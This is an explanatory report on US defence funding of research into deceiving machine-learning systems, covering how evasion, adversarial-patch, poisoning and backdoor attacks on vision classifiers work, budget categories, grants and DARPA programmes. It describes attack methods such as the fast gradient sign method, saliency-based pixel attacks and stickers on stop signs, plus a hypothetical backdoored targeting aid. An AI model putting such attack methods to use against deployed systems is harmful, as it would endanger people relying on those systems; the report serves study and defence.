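# Military funding of research on deceiving machine learning, and the time from laboratory result to fielded technology

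## How learning systems are deceived, and how defence research is organised

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately mislead computer systems that learn from data, and how to prevent it. Defence research agencies, especially in the United States, fund work on the problem at universities, companies and their own laboratories. Much of their stated concern is with vehicles, drones and robots that use a trained network to steer or identify objects, since an opponent who misleads the network can make the machine err. Officials who describe this research often say it needs about ten years or more to become something soldiers can use. To judge that estimate, readers need to know something about how the deception works, because that determines what a finished product would be. They also need to know something about how the US military funds research, because the number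 of years depends heavily on where one starts to count.

### From an input to a score

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as pictures that show a truck and pictures that do not. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel, or three per pixel if the picture is in colour. The simplest trained classifier, a linear one, has a weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products to get a score. If the score is above some threshold, the answer is "truck". Training adjusts the weights until the scores fall on the right side of the threshold for as many example pictures as possible.

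Suppose a linear classifier has 100 inputs and labels a picture a truck when its score is above zero. Each weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a certain picture of a truck scores +0.4. An attacker who knows the weights lowers each input that has a positive weight by 0.05 and raises each input that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change lowers the score by only 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, but all 100 together lower it by 0.5, to −0.1, so the classifier no longer labels the picture a truck.

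With 10,000 inputs, and the same weights and starting score, a change of 0.0005 to each input does the same. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 an ordinary 8-bit image file records steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the attacker needs roughly an eighth of the smallest step the file can hold. (The file would round so small a change away. Moving every pixel by one whole step would shift the score by almost 4.)

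*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the general rule. If an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε, and the weights have average size m, the score can move by up to ε × m × n. Because n is very large for images, the score can move a lot even when ε is tiny.

The changes have to be aimed, though. Had the attacker in the 100-input case moved each input up or down by 0.05 at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the score would typically have moved by about 0.05, a tenth as far as with aimed changes. With 10,000 inputs, random changes would typically move the score only a hundredth as far as aimed ones. A model can therefore cope well with grainy pictures and still fail against an attacker. For the same reason, training on grainy pictures gives little protection. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit-reading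 network on randomly altered images, its error rate under attack was 86% with one kind of noise and 90% with another, compared with 89% for a network without such training.

### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network stacks many layers of weighted sums, with a simple bend between one layer and the next (a common choice replaces every negative sum with zero). It has no single list of weights running from pixels to score. For any particular picture, however, calculus supplies a substitute, the gradient, which gives the amount by which the output would change for a very small change in each pixel. The attacker can treat those numbers as if they were weights. The "fast gradient sign method" of Goodfellow and colleagues does exactly this, adding to the picture x the alteration

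η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where J measures the network's error, θ stands for its weights and y is the correct label. In words: move every pixel by the same small amount, each in whichever direction makes the error grow.

This crude method worked, which it should not have done if deep networks were highly non-linear. On handwritten digits, with ε set to a quarter of the brightness scale, the changes were visible but a person could still read the digits easily. A linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. An ε of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image network of the time, gave to a photograph.

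The attacks also transfer: an image altered to fool one network often fools another that the attacker has never had access to. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute this to different models learning similar weights when they are trained on the same task. In their test on altered images of digits, when a linear classifier and a deep network both misclassified an image, the two models gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

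Deep networks differ from linear models in two ways that matter here. First, a deep network's gradient is accurate only very close to the picture, so attackers do better by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each than by taking a single step. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, count this against the linear account, which has trouble explaining why repeated steps help so much. Second, a deep network can, at least in principle, keep its output constant around each training picture and still give different pictures different labels, which a linear model cannot do. This helps the defender, and training on adversarial examples (inputs deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output) makes use of it. Such training cut the digit network's error under the one-step attack from 89.4%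 to 17.9%, although the network remained very confident in its remaining mistakes.

Why deep networks are so easy to fool remains an open question. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) called the linear explanation "currently generally accepted" but disputed it, arguing that the boundary between classes is tilted and lies very close to the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the observation that networks represent more features than they have units, so the features overlap. An attacker can change many unrelated features slightly, and the overlaps add up in the one feature that matters, then again in the next layer. In toy models that represented 100 features with 20 units, models with more overlap were more vulnerable, and training against attacks reduced the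 overlap. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only how such training affects overlap, because nobody yet knows how to adjust the overlap directly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also pursues the idea that attacks exploit overlapping features.

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation for why networks can be deceived. The images that an ordinary network confidently labels "cat" spread through about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour picture, while real photographs of any one class vary along only about 20. As a result, almost any picture is close to one that the network would label "cat". Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions of confidently labelled images resisted attack better, which is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it.

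An engineer would try different defences depending on which of these accounts they accepted. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), compares the field with cryptography, where mathematicians can prove some methods secure under stated conditions. No such proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, so a purchasing officer cannot write a proven guarantee of security into a contract. Engineers have to rely on tests of each defence, and a new attack may defeat a defence that passed them.

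### Kinds of attack

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the inputs to a model in use without altering the model itself. All the examples so far are of this kind. Elie Alhajjar, a mathematician at the US Military Academy at West Point, gives two hypothetical military examples: an autonomous weapon might mistake friendly vehicles for enemy ones, or a detector might label an enemy fighter jet as a bird. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Alhajjar (2022) also argues that commanders most want robots in territory the enemy holds or contests, where the enemy has the most control over what the cameras record.

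An opponent in the field usually cannot make tiny changes to 10,000 separate pixels, but he can put up a printed sheet. An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, placed on or near an object, that makes a vision model misread or miss it. One example would be a panel lashed to the roof of a supply truck so that a drone's detector misses the truck. By the same arithmetic as before, changing 100 of the 10,000 inputs by 0.05 shifts the score exactly as far as changing all of them by 0.0005, so an attacker who can alter only one per cent of the picture can compensate with stronger changes, which he need not hide. He does have to overcome distance, viewing angle, light and the limits of the camera. NIST notes that a detector, which searches a scene for objects, is harder to fool than a classifier, which labels a single image, because the pattern must work in many candidate boxes of different sizes.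 Researchers have carried out successful physical attacks with printed spectacle frames and, in a much-cited experiment, with stickers on a stop sign.

In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns, so that it learns something wrong. Suppose an army regularly retrains its vehicle detector on drone footage from the front. An opponent could disguise rocket launchers as civilian lorries for some weeks, let the analysts label them as lorries, and bring up more of them once the detector has learned to do the same. The oldest examples NIST lists come from computer security. Researchers poisoned a system for generating computer-worm signatures in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008.

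A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a contractor might build a targeting aid on a publicly available network that someone has trained to label any vehicle bearing a certain yellow square as an ambulance. The aid would pass its acceptance tests because no test picture contains the square. In most backdoor attacks, the attacker must tamper with the training data and later get the trigger in front of the camera. An attacker who controls the training code can also plant a backdoor, a risk NIST notes when an organisation outsources training.

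Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack he knows the model's inner workings, as he might after recovering a crashed drone and copying the network from its memory. In a black-box attack he does not, and can at most submit inputs and watch the results, for instance by setting out decoys and noting which ones the drones circle. NIST reserves "white-box" for full knowledge, including the training data, so it would class the crashed-drone case as "gray-box", its term for everything in between. Testers use white-box attacks because they show the worst case. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds his own network for the same task, makes a white-box attack on it, and tries the result on the real target, which makes the distinction less clear in practice.

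Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when inputs are altered, whether by nature or by an opponent. The methods NIST considers most promising all have drawbacks. Training on adversarial examples and averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of an input both reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, while formal verification needs a great deal of computing. GARD, a programme of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), aimed to improve on these methods.

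### Budget categories and readiness levels

The US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, labels its spending on research, development, test and evaluation by type of work. The first four labels matter most here. The descriptions below follow the official definitions reprinted in the National Academies' *Budget Activity Definitions*, and the dollar amounts come from the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026).

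| Code | Name | What the money pays for | Fiscal 2025, actual | Fiscal 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Study of fundamentals, with no product in mind | $2.7 billion | $2.1 billion |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Work on a recognised military need, as far as showing that a solution is feasible | $6.2 billion | $6.1 billion |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and prototypes for field experiments or simulated trials | $9.8 billion | $17.4 billion |
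| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes tried in a realistic operating environment | $35.7 billion | $103.8 billion |

Work on deception could pass through all four. A mathematician who studies why adversarial examples exist is doing 6.1 research. Developing a training method that makes vehicle detectors in general harder to fool would fall under 6.2. Trying the improved detector on a test vehicle would fall under 6.3, and installing it in the prototype of a vehicle the Army plans to buy would fall under 6.4.

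The department calls the first three categories together "science and technology". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), they received $18.9 billion in fiscal 2025, which was 13% of all research and development money and 2.5% of the whole defence budget. As the table shows, the 2027 request would cut basic research by a fifth from its 2025 level and nearly triple funding for category 6.4, though more than half of the 6.4 figure depends on money outside the annual appropriations.

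The largest share in 2025, 37%, went to category 6.7, which pays for upgrades to equipment that troops already have or that the department has cleared for full production. This category matters here because a better-protected network for a drone already in service could arrive as a software upgrade, without a new weapon or lengthy progress through the earlier categories.

Defence projects are also graded by technology readiness level, a scale of maturity. At level 1, researchers have observed a basic principle. At level 3, they have shown by experiment that the idea can work, and at level 4, its components work together in a laboratory. Level 6 means that a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, level 7 that one has worked in an operational environment, and level 9 that the finished system has worked successfully in actual operations. Projects in funding category 6.3 generally sit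 at levels 4 to 6. The scale is an unreliable measure of resistance to deception, because a detector can reach level 6 in trials where nobody tried to fool it, unless the trial's designers count a clever opponent as part of the relevant environment.

Even a successful 6.3 project need not go further. Under the official definition, such projects "do not necessarily lead to subsequent development or procurement phases", although they should aim to move into procurement within the department's current multi-year spending plan.

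### Who funds, who does the work and who buys

The Army Research Laboratory, the Army's main laboratory for fundamental research, employs its own scientists, but the Army Research Office, which is part of it, employs few and mainly funds others. The National Academies' *2018-2020 Assessment of the Army Research Office* (2021) says the office runs the Army's outside programme of basic research, chiefly at universities but also in large and small businesses. Its bigger team grants typically ran to $1.25 million a year for five years, so one grant can last half of the decade that officials mention. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences*, a digest of budget documents, lists "avoiding technological surprises" among the Army's aims for its main basic research line. Work on deception can serve that aim by warning the Army about a weakness, even if it never leads to a device.

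DARPA serves the whole Defense Department and draws on the defence-wide account instead of the Army's. It has no laboratories. Its programme managers, who stay for a few years, set a technical goal, hire teams from universities and companies to pursue it, and close the programme when its term ends. Its basic research line exists to "discover new scientific phenomena" and explore their defence uses, according to another HigherGov summary. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) works in much the same way for the intelligence agencies. It developed under the Director of National Intelligence, outside the Defense Department, and its customers are analysts more often than soldiers.

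Universities do much of the early work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), they received $1.56 billion in fiscal 2022, nearly half of the Department of Defense's basic research money, and the department supplied 46% of all federal funds for university research in computer and information sciences. Companies and government laboratories do most of the later work.

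None of these funders equips an army. To buy something in quantity, the Army needs an approved requirement (a formal statement of what the equipment must do) and a programme of record (an acquisition programme with its own place in the budget). A research manager cannot create either. According to the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022), the laboratories and the people who wrote the requirements for priority equipment both answered at that time to Army Futures Command, a headquarters set up in 2018, while the law gave an assistant secretary of the Army overall supervision of acquisition. The National Academies committee found confusion over whether the command or the assistant secretary had the final say on research.

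The split is sensible because a funder of basic research should back ideas that will probably fail, while a buyer has to answer for price, spare parts, training and repair over decades, and has no use for a method that works on only one data set. But it also means that finished research can sit waiting for a buyer. In a 2017 directive the Army said that it took three to five years to approve a requirement and generally another decade to design, build and test a new weapon system. The Army was arguing for a new command, so it had reason to emphasise the delays, and its figures were for weapon systems, not software. To help research reach buyers, the Army has redirected some of its 6.4 funding into "technology maturation initiatives", a budget line that came to $257 million in fiscal 2025.

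### Where a lag starts and stops

Research managers use "transition" to mean the handover of a research product to an organisation that will develop, buy or use it. Fielding means issuing a working system to military units. The Army Research Office says its results go to the Army's research and development community, to industry or to academia, and each such handover counts as a transition. The National Academies panels praised the "impressive examples of transitions" in the office's computing programmes, where the recipients were other Army and Defense Department research groups and, in some cases, companies. A funder can therefore report many transitions in a year when nothing reaches military units. The panels also complained that the office's information sciences programmes lacked clear and consistent measures of their impact.

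A lag is the time between two named events, and the path from laboratory to unit offers at least five to choose from:

1. the first publication of an effect or a method;
2. the first defence grant or contract to work on it;
3. the first successful trial in a prototype, at about level 6;
4. its adoption by a programme of record, which is the transition that matters most to a buyer;
5. the first issue to a unit.

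If these five events fell in years 0, 2, 7, 10 and 14 for a protective method, the lag would be fourteen years from publication to fielding, twelve from first grant to fielding, and four from adoption to fielding. An official who said "about ten years" would be correct about the time from publication to adoption, but a listener who thought the official meant the time until soldiers had the equipment would underestimate the wait by four years.

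Even the starting date can be hard to determine. NIST traces evasion attacks to theoretical work in 1988, attacks on spam filters in 2004 and gradient-based attacks on neural networks in 2013. A lag measured from 2013 is 25 years shorter than one measured from 1988. At the high end, the National Academies' review of the Army Research Office puts the time for basic research to produce benefits at "30 years and beyond", three times the figure that officials usually give for this field.

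All of this applies to equipment that an army buys. An opponent can use an attack without a formal requirement or a programme of record. Once a method is published, he may need little more than the time to adapt the pattern to the target and print it.

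## What grants, solicitations and budgets show about who pays and for what

Funding records can show when a piece of research received its first defence grant, one date from which an official might count the years to fielding. They also show what the funder hoped to get for the money. They contain much less information about results, because universities and agencies announce awards before anyone knows how the work will turn out.

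### From one professor's grant to a ten-year alliance

A single-investigator grant funds a professor's own idea. The Army Research Office's *Broad Agency Announcement for Fundamental Research* (2017) was open to proposals from April 2017 to March 2022, and the office funded those it judged best. Such grants typically last about three years, and the professor is free to publish. A 2023 call from the Army Research Laboratory also lists short-term awards and awards for early-career researchers.

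Stanley Chan's project at Purdue is another example. In Purdue University's *ECE researchers to study adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2020), Chan describes projecting a computed pattern onto a solid object so that a camera system misidentifies it. The attacker doesn't need to print or attach anything, and can switch the pattern off. Chan said that only a handful of studies had shown results in real surroundings. He planned to analyse mathematically how the surroundings affect the attack, then look for defences. Purdue did not give the size of the award.

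The agencies choose the topics for larger awards to several universities, mainly through the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative. According to Grantexec, a grants database, a 2026 call lists topics by sponsoring agency, and applicants are urged to talk to the official in charge of a topic before they apply. A team can receive up to $7.5 million over five years. HigherGov puts the total at about $170 million, enough for about 23 teams at the maximum award. The scheme pays for basic research, which universities normally publish.

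An alliance pairs the Army's scientists with a fixed group of universities for up to ten years. In September 2013 the Army signed a cooperative agreement, a type of award in which the agency's staff share the work, with a consortium led by Penn State. The other members were Carnegie Mellon, Indiana University and the University of California's campuses at Davis and Riverside. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Army announces Cybersecurity Collaborative Research Alliance to explore underlying cyber science* (2013), the Army would pay $3.3 million to $5.2 million a year for five years, with an option for five more. Penn State put the total at $23.2 million, plus $25 million if the Army took up the option.

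The Army and the universities both choose the topics in an alliance. UC Davis said that university and Army researchers would develop the programme jointly. Alexander Kott of the Army laboratory saw another advantage in "influencing and guiding the research community" towards the Army's problems. Members publish their work as usual, often with Army scientists as co-authors.

A second alliance, on the "Internet of Battlefield Things", followed in October 2017. The phrase covers networked sensors, vehicles, robots, weapons and devices that soldiers wear. IoBT REIGN, a consortium under the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, received $25 million for the first five of a possible ten years. SRI International (2018), a research institute in California, led the work on security. The alliance worked mainly on analysing battlefield data, so only part of the $25 million went to work related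 to deception.

The Army laboratory also makes smaller cooperative agreements, including one worth up to $3.7 million over five years for SCRAMBLE, a project that Purdue runs with Princeton. According to Purdue University's *Research to bring more secure software for autonomous battlefield operations* (2020), the aim is a prototype set of programs, in three parts, for drones and other unmanned machines. Prateek Mittal's group at Princeton works on learning methods that cope with uncertain, incomplete or maliciously altered data, including data that an enemy has poisoned. David Inouye at Purdue works on methods that explain why a machine's performance has changed, for example because of bad weather or an attack, so that a soldier can decide whether to keep trusting it. Saurabh Bagchi and Mung Chiang, also at Purdue, work on running the programs securely across several machines, since different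 parts may run in a drone, a tank and a soldier's backpack. Army researchers were to try the result on the laboratory's test bed for autonomous systems.

The budget category of this work is a poor guide to how close it is to use. SCRAMBLE belongs to the Army Artificial Intelligence Innovation Institute, which HigherGov's *University and Industry Research Centers* lists under a basic research line (category 6.1). Yet Purdue promised a prototype and an Army trial within five years.

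DARPA's exploratory contracts are the quickest to arrange. DARPA's *Program Announcement for Artificial Intelligence Exploration (AIE)* (2018) sets out the steps:

1. DARPA publishes a short notice on a topic of its choosing, with the intention of getting from idea to research in under 90 days.
2. A contractor makes a feasibility study lasting three to nine months.
3. If DARPA likes the outcome and has the money, the contractor spends another nine to fifteen months on a proof of concept.

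The two phases together may cost no more than $1 million, and DARPA did not expect them to take more than 18 months. DARPA pays fixed sums as the contractor reaches agreed milestones.

Publication is less certain here because DARPA expected to require some contractors to ask permission before publishing anything, depending on the contractor and the work. Proposals still have to be unclassified, and Defense Department policy is to leave fundamental research as open as possible. DARPA had no plans to buy anything at the end of the 18-month exploration, although the rules let it award a production contract directly to a contractor who completes the whole prototype project.

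DARPA still uses this kind of contract. A recent call on high-assurance AI has the same two phases and a higher ceiling of $2 million. Under the newer rules, DARPA allows itself 120 days from idea to start.

University work may also become less open. In May 2026 the Army Research Laboratory's *Army Research Office to launch academic initiative for sensitive, high-impact research* (2026) announced a Trusted Partner Program that would let universities do research "at the highest levels of security". The Army Research Office has so far been among the most open military funders. If adversarial machine learning moves into the new programme, later funding records will show less of it.

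### The Army's part in a founding paper

One of the most important early papers on attacking deep networks, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), came out of the cyber security alliance. It shows how to fool a network by making large changes to a few inputs, rather than small changes to all of them as the fast gradient sign method does. The attacker first calculates how much each pixel affects the network's score for each possible label, which the paper calls the "forward derivative" (the Jacobian matrix of the function the network has learned). The attacker then ranks the pixels by how far they push the score towards the target label and away from the others, alters the highest-ranked ones, and repeats until the label changes.

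On handwritten digits, the attack worked 97.1% of the time and altered an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of the 784 in each image. Each altered image took less than a second to make. The attacker needs the network's design and weights but not its training data. As a motivating example, Papernot and colleagues described a driverless car that fails to stop because someone has slightly altered a stop sign.

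Three of the six authors worked at Penn State, one at Wisconsin and one at Carnegie Mellon. The sixth, Ananthram Swami, worked at the Army Research Laboratory and managed the alliance for the Army. Patrick McDaniel, the second author, was his counterpart at the universities. The acknowledgements name the alliance's cooperative agreement. The paper was therefore much closer to joint work between the Army and the universities than to independent academic research funded by a distant sponsor.

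The Army signed the agreement 26 months before the paper appeared. Its announcement at the time listed the research areas as risk, detection, "agility" (rearranging a network's defences quickly) and the human side of all three. It did not mention machine learning, and the alliance seems to have taken up the deception of deep networks after the funding began. A lag measured from the first Army money would therefore start in 2013, probably before anyone in the alliance had thought of the project, while one measured from publication would start in 2015.

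Defence money was not behind every founding paper. Goodfellow and colleagues, who published a year before Papernot and colleagues, all worked at Google.

The academic side of the field was small, and the same names recur in later awards, so counting announcements would overstate how many groups the Defense Department supports. The University of Wisconsin-Madison lists McDaniel, Somesh Jha and Matt Fredrikson, who all co-wrote the 2015 paper, in a defence-funded team that studies how people and software can defend networks together. UC Riverside, a member of the 2013 alliance, later won a DARPA contract to attack machine vision.

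### What the Army laboratory said it wanted

*AI-enabled Real-time Situational Understanding at the Tactical Edge* (Pham, 2017) presented the laboratory's aims to an Army workshop on adversarial machine learning. The laboratory wanted learning methods that run across many small devices, resist deceptive inputs and perform measurably close to the best that a poor battlefield network allows. Pham proposed to catalogue the weaknesses that follow from a model's assumptions and to measure how much accuracy a user must give up for more resistance to manipulation. A separate effort would help commanders work out what an enemy is doing while the enemy tries to mislead them.

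Pham also told the workshop that there had been "little effort" outside the Army's cyber alliance to model the intrinsic vulnerabilities of machine learning. That is hard to accept, given what Google's researchers had published three years earlier. He made the claim on a slide about why the Army laboratory should do the work, so he had an incentive to play down other groups' research. His better argument was that soldiers have little data, little computing power and unreliable connections, conditions that companies had less reason to study.

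*Cracking the Code on Adversarial Machine Learning*, an article from the defence electronics association AFCEA, reports that Swami and his colleague Brian Jalaian wanted general defences with some mathematical guarantee, whereas researchers had been answering attacks one at a time. They also wanted to find out how little a defender needs to know about an attack in advance, ideally nothing. Jalaian hoped for models that would resist all known attacks and a class of attacks not yet thought of. NIST found in 2025 that no security proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, which suggests that this goal was still far off.

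The laboratory's own experiments were more modest. A panel that visited in June 2019 described one in the National Academies' *2019-2020 Assessment of the Army Research Laboratory* (2020). Army and university researchers composed traffic to evade a program that detects network attacks, and the share of attacks it missed rose from 0 to 24%. The program was a support-vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier than a deep network, which suited a problem with little data. The panel approved of the method as a way to learn how to build better defences, and named deep networks as the next challenge.

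This project concerned computer networks, as did much of the laboratory's other work on deception. According to the National Academies' *2024 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2025), the laboratory's programme still included adversarial machine learning in August 2024, as a way to keep self-managing communication networks running under attack. The same review lists strategies for cyber deception and counter-deception. Funding for "adversarial machine learning" therefore does not always concern vehicles that use machine vision. The awards that deal with cameras and autonomous machines went mostly to universities.

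### The alliance budget up to the 2027 request

The Army pays for most of its alliances through project AB7. The project received $58.1 million in 2024 and $57.7 million in 2025, and the Army asked for $29.7 million for 2026, according to Forecast International's *U.S. Army Cyber Science Looks to the Edges of Machine Learning*. The 2026 request appears to cut the Army's support by about half.

Forecast International, a defence market analyst, attributes the drop to the transfer of much of the money into a new budget line for basic research on electronic warfare. That line includes its own alliance project, A62. The table gives the figures in millions of dollars. The two alliance projects have no figures in the last two columns because the Department of War's summary does not divide budget lines into projects.

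| Army basic research | 2025 | 2026, requested | 2026, enacted | 2027, requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University and Industry Research Centers | 109.7 | 69.4 | 72.4 | 53.6 |
| of which alliances (AB7) | 57.7 | 29.7 | – | – |
| Electronic Warfare Basic Research | 0 | 88.1 | 94.9 | 64.0 |
| of which alliances (A62) | 0 | 57.9 | – | – |
| Cyber Collaborative Research Alliance | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
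| Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning | 9.9 | 7.0 | 17.0 | 0 |

Funding for AB7 fell by $28 million, and the new alliance project was to get $57.9 million, so transfers could explain the whole drop. The published totals do not show how much of the new project's money came from AB7. HigherGov's *Electronic Warfare Basic Research* describes the new budget line as drawing on several earlier ones, and its alliance project covers many subjects, including lasers, nuclear clocks, energy storage and low-power computer chips. The two projects total $87.6 million for alliances in 2026, about 50% more than in 2025, but some of that is older work under a new heading.

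The move also grouped the research with different work. HigherGov lists the Internet of Battlefield Things under the new project, where its purposes include disrupting an adversary by exploiting networked devices. The project summary does not mention adversarial machine learning, but a budget description is not enough to tell whether the alliance dropped its security research or only stopped advertising it.

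The cyber security alliance is a better gauge of money for this subject because it has had its own budget figures from the start. The U.S. Army's *University and Industry Research Centers* (2015) lists $2.9 million for 2014 and $4.2 million for 2015. Later budget books, the U.S. Army's *University and Industry Research Centers* (2017) and *University & Industry Rsch Ctrs* (2018), show a little over $3 million a year from 2016 to 2018 and a request for $4.9 million for 2019. From then until 2026 the figure stayed between $5 million and $5.5 million a year, according to HigherGov's *Cyber Collaborative Research Alliance*. The total for the thirteen years is just over $58 million. In 2025 the alliance received about 1% of the Army's basic research spending, and that money paid for a good deal besides adversarial machine learning.

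For 2027 the Army requested nothing under that heading or for its basic research line on artificial intelligence. According to HigherGov's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Basic Research*, that line had supported work inside and outside the Army on tasks such as target detection and autonomous manoeuvre. The Army's lines for applied research and advanced technology development in artificial intelligence are also blank. The Department of War's summary gives no reason.

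The Army may have folded the work into other lines, as it did in 2026. But each of the four remaining basic research lines would shrink, and the total would fall by more than a quarter, from $554 million to $396 million. Any alliance that continued within those lines would have to displace other work. Congress can change the request, though. For 2026 the Army asked for $7.0 million for basic research on artificial intelligence, and Congress gave it $17.0 million.

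### Money for protection and money for attack

Research on deceiving machine learning systems can help an army protect its own machines or defeat an opponent's. These two aims can be hard to separate, as in DARPA's Techniques for Machine Vision Disruption programme, which the agency announced in April 2020 as one of its exploratory topics.

DARPA wanted ways to make vision networks fail. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Tech That Can Trick Computer Vision* (2020) reports that contractors had to develop "universal" attacks in the first phase and show that they worked on at least three networks. In the optional second phase, they would test the attacks further and look for the principles that made them effective. The attacks also had to show promise on video.

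Two of the conditions suggest that the intended targets were an enemy's machines. Contractors could not use any knowledge of the target's training images or internal design, including the number of layers. Someone trying to blind a foreign drone usually lacks this information, while someone testing his own detector has it and would do better to use it. The patterns also had to work in conditions they would meet in the field. Jordan Smith, a reporter for the trade publication MeriTalk, quotes DARPA's requirement that they work at different distances and angles, in natural viewing conditions and with the subject partly hidden.

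The call also had an unusual measure of success, as DARPA asked for attacks that "whiten" the probabilities a classifier gives to the possible labels, so that the top answer is probably wrong but could be any of the wrong ones. This would suit someone hiding a truck from a drone, since any wrong label would do, but it would be less useful for making the drone mistake the truck for an ambulance.

Gregory Avicola, who managed the programme, told Nextgov that it was basic research into why the structure of deep networks leaves them open to attack, and that it could lead to more trustworthy networks. This defensive argument has some merit. Enemies will seldom know the inner workings of American models either, so a defender needs to know what an attacker could do without that knowledge. A method that fools three unrelated networks may also reveal a weakness they share.

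UC Riverside, one of the winners, said in *New DARPA Grant on Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) that it had received almost $1 million to understand the vulnerability of computer vision to attack, with possible applications in autonomous vehicles, surveillance and national defence. *UC Riverside computer scientists receive grant to improve security* (Ober, 2020) instead describes the same money as funding for "robust context-aware machine vision", a way of making networks harder to fool.

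A contractor's required deliverables show what funding is for more reliably than the hopes of a funder or press office. In the first phase of the DARPA programme, the contractor had to deliver a working attack on networks whose design it didn't know. Improved defences were a possible later benefit, but the terms Nextgov reported did not require anyone to build them. By this test, the programme funded work on attacks, though its defensive purpose was sincere and reasonable.

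By the same test, SCRAMBLE counts as protection, as do DARPA's GARD programme, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) and IARPA's TrojAI, a programme for detecting backdoors. Chan's projector experiments fall in between because he set out to study both the attack and the defence.

A few records openly describe offensive uses. The Army laboratory awarded $72 million to a group of universities led by Carnegie Mellon for research on artificial intelligence in battle. According to Route Fifty's *ARL taps universities for battlefield AI research*, the work would support "adversarial learning to defeat the enemy's AI", along with autonomous movement, networks that adapt to interference and analysis of conflicting data. No published breakdown shows how much went to each. HigherGov's summary of the cyber security alliance's plans for 2025 includes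 both countermeasures against attacks on the Army's own learning systems and cyber deception techniques for the Army to use against others.

Judging by the awards whose purpose is clear, more of the public money specifically for this subject went to protecting models than to attacking them. But an opponent's attack and a defender's test use the same mathematics, and any paper from the defensive projects that explains how a model fails is also useful to someone who wants to make it fail.

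### Partners and funders outside the United States

American money reaches some foreign researchers. Melbourne, Macquarie and Newcastle, three of the seven universities in the Wisconsin team on human and software defenders, are Australian. According to HigherGov's summary of the research centres budget line, the Army also runs technology centres around the world that seek out promising basic research at foreign universities and give it seed money. DARPA's rules for exploratory contracts allow foreign organisations to take part, subject to export and security law, but the 2026 call for multi-university awards was open only to American institutions. The Department of War requested $5.1 million for 2027 for an Army budget line called NATO Research and Development, but the summary of that line does not list the projects it supports.

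These records cover what the United States spends abroad. They contain no figures for what Britain, China or the other NATO countries themselves spend on adversarial machine learning, so they are not evidence that the United States is either ahead or falling behind.

### What the public record leaves out

Classified work is the largest gap in the record. The Department of War's summary lists $35.3 billion for classified research and development programmes in 2025, about a quarter of the total, and $58.7 billion in the request for 2027, but doesn't give their subjects. The Army's basic research lines add up to the published total, so there is no classified line among them, but classified lines appear from applied research onwards. The record is therefore most complete for university science and becomes less complete as the work gets closer to a usable device.

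Public awards probably understate the share of money that goes to attack rather than protection. Publishing a general method for making networks harder to fool does little harm, but a pattern that blinds a particular foreign missile would lose much of its value once the other side knew about it, so the Army would have good reason to classify it. These sources don't show how much higher the true share is.

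Corporate spending is also hard to trace, because companies rarely publish what they spend on a single research topic. Google funded some of the most influential early work but publishes no budget that shows how much it spent. The ceiling on a DARPA exploratory contract includes any contribution from the contractor, so the government may pay less than $1 million for a $1 million project.

Funding records also can't establish whether the research would have happened without the Defense Department. Google's papers suggest that much of the basic science would have appeared anyway, as does a five-year, $9.98 million grant that McDaniel won from the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency, for a Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning. Penn State describes the center's purpose as understanding and managing the security risks of machine learning, which is close to what the Army's scientists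 wanted. The grant, at about $2 million a year, was smaller than the Army's alliance but of the same order of magnitude. But McDaniel had worked with Army money for years, which may have helped him win the civilian grant.

The case for the Army's influence is stronger for work that companies had little reason to fund. Google, for example, had little need for a detector that runs in a backpack on a jammed network, or for a test bed where soldiers can find out whether they would trust such a detector.

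## Experiments on road signs, cars and robots

The best-known experiment on deceiving machine vision seems to have had no defence funding. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a trained classifier then labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign. Their acknowledgements list the National Science Foundation, private foundations and university centres, but no defence agency. People in defence research have still adopted the example, and sometimes describe it as if it had happened to a car.

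### The stickered stop sign

Changes that fool a network in one photograph often stop working when the camera moves. Eykholt and colleagues therefore looked for a single pattern, δ, that would work across many photographs of the sign. They minimised

λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS + averageᵢ J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*),

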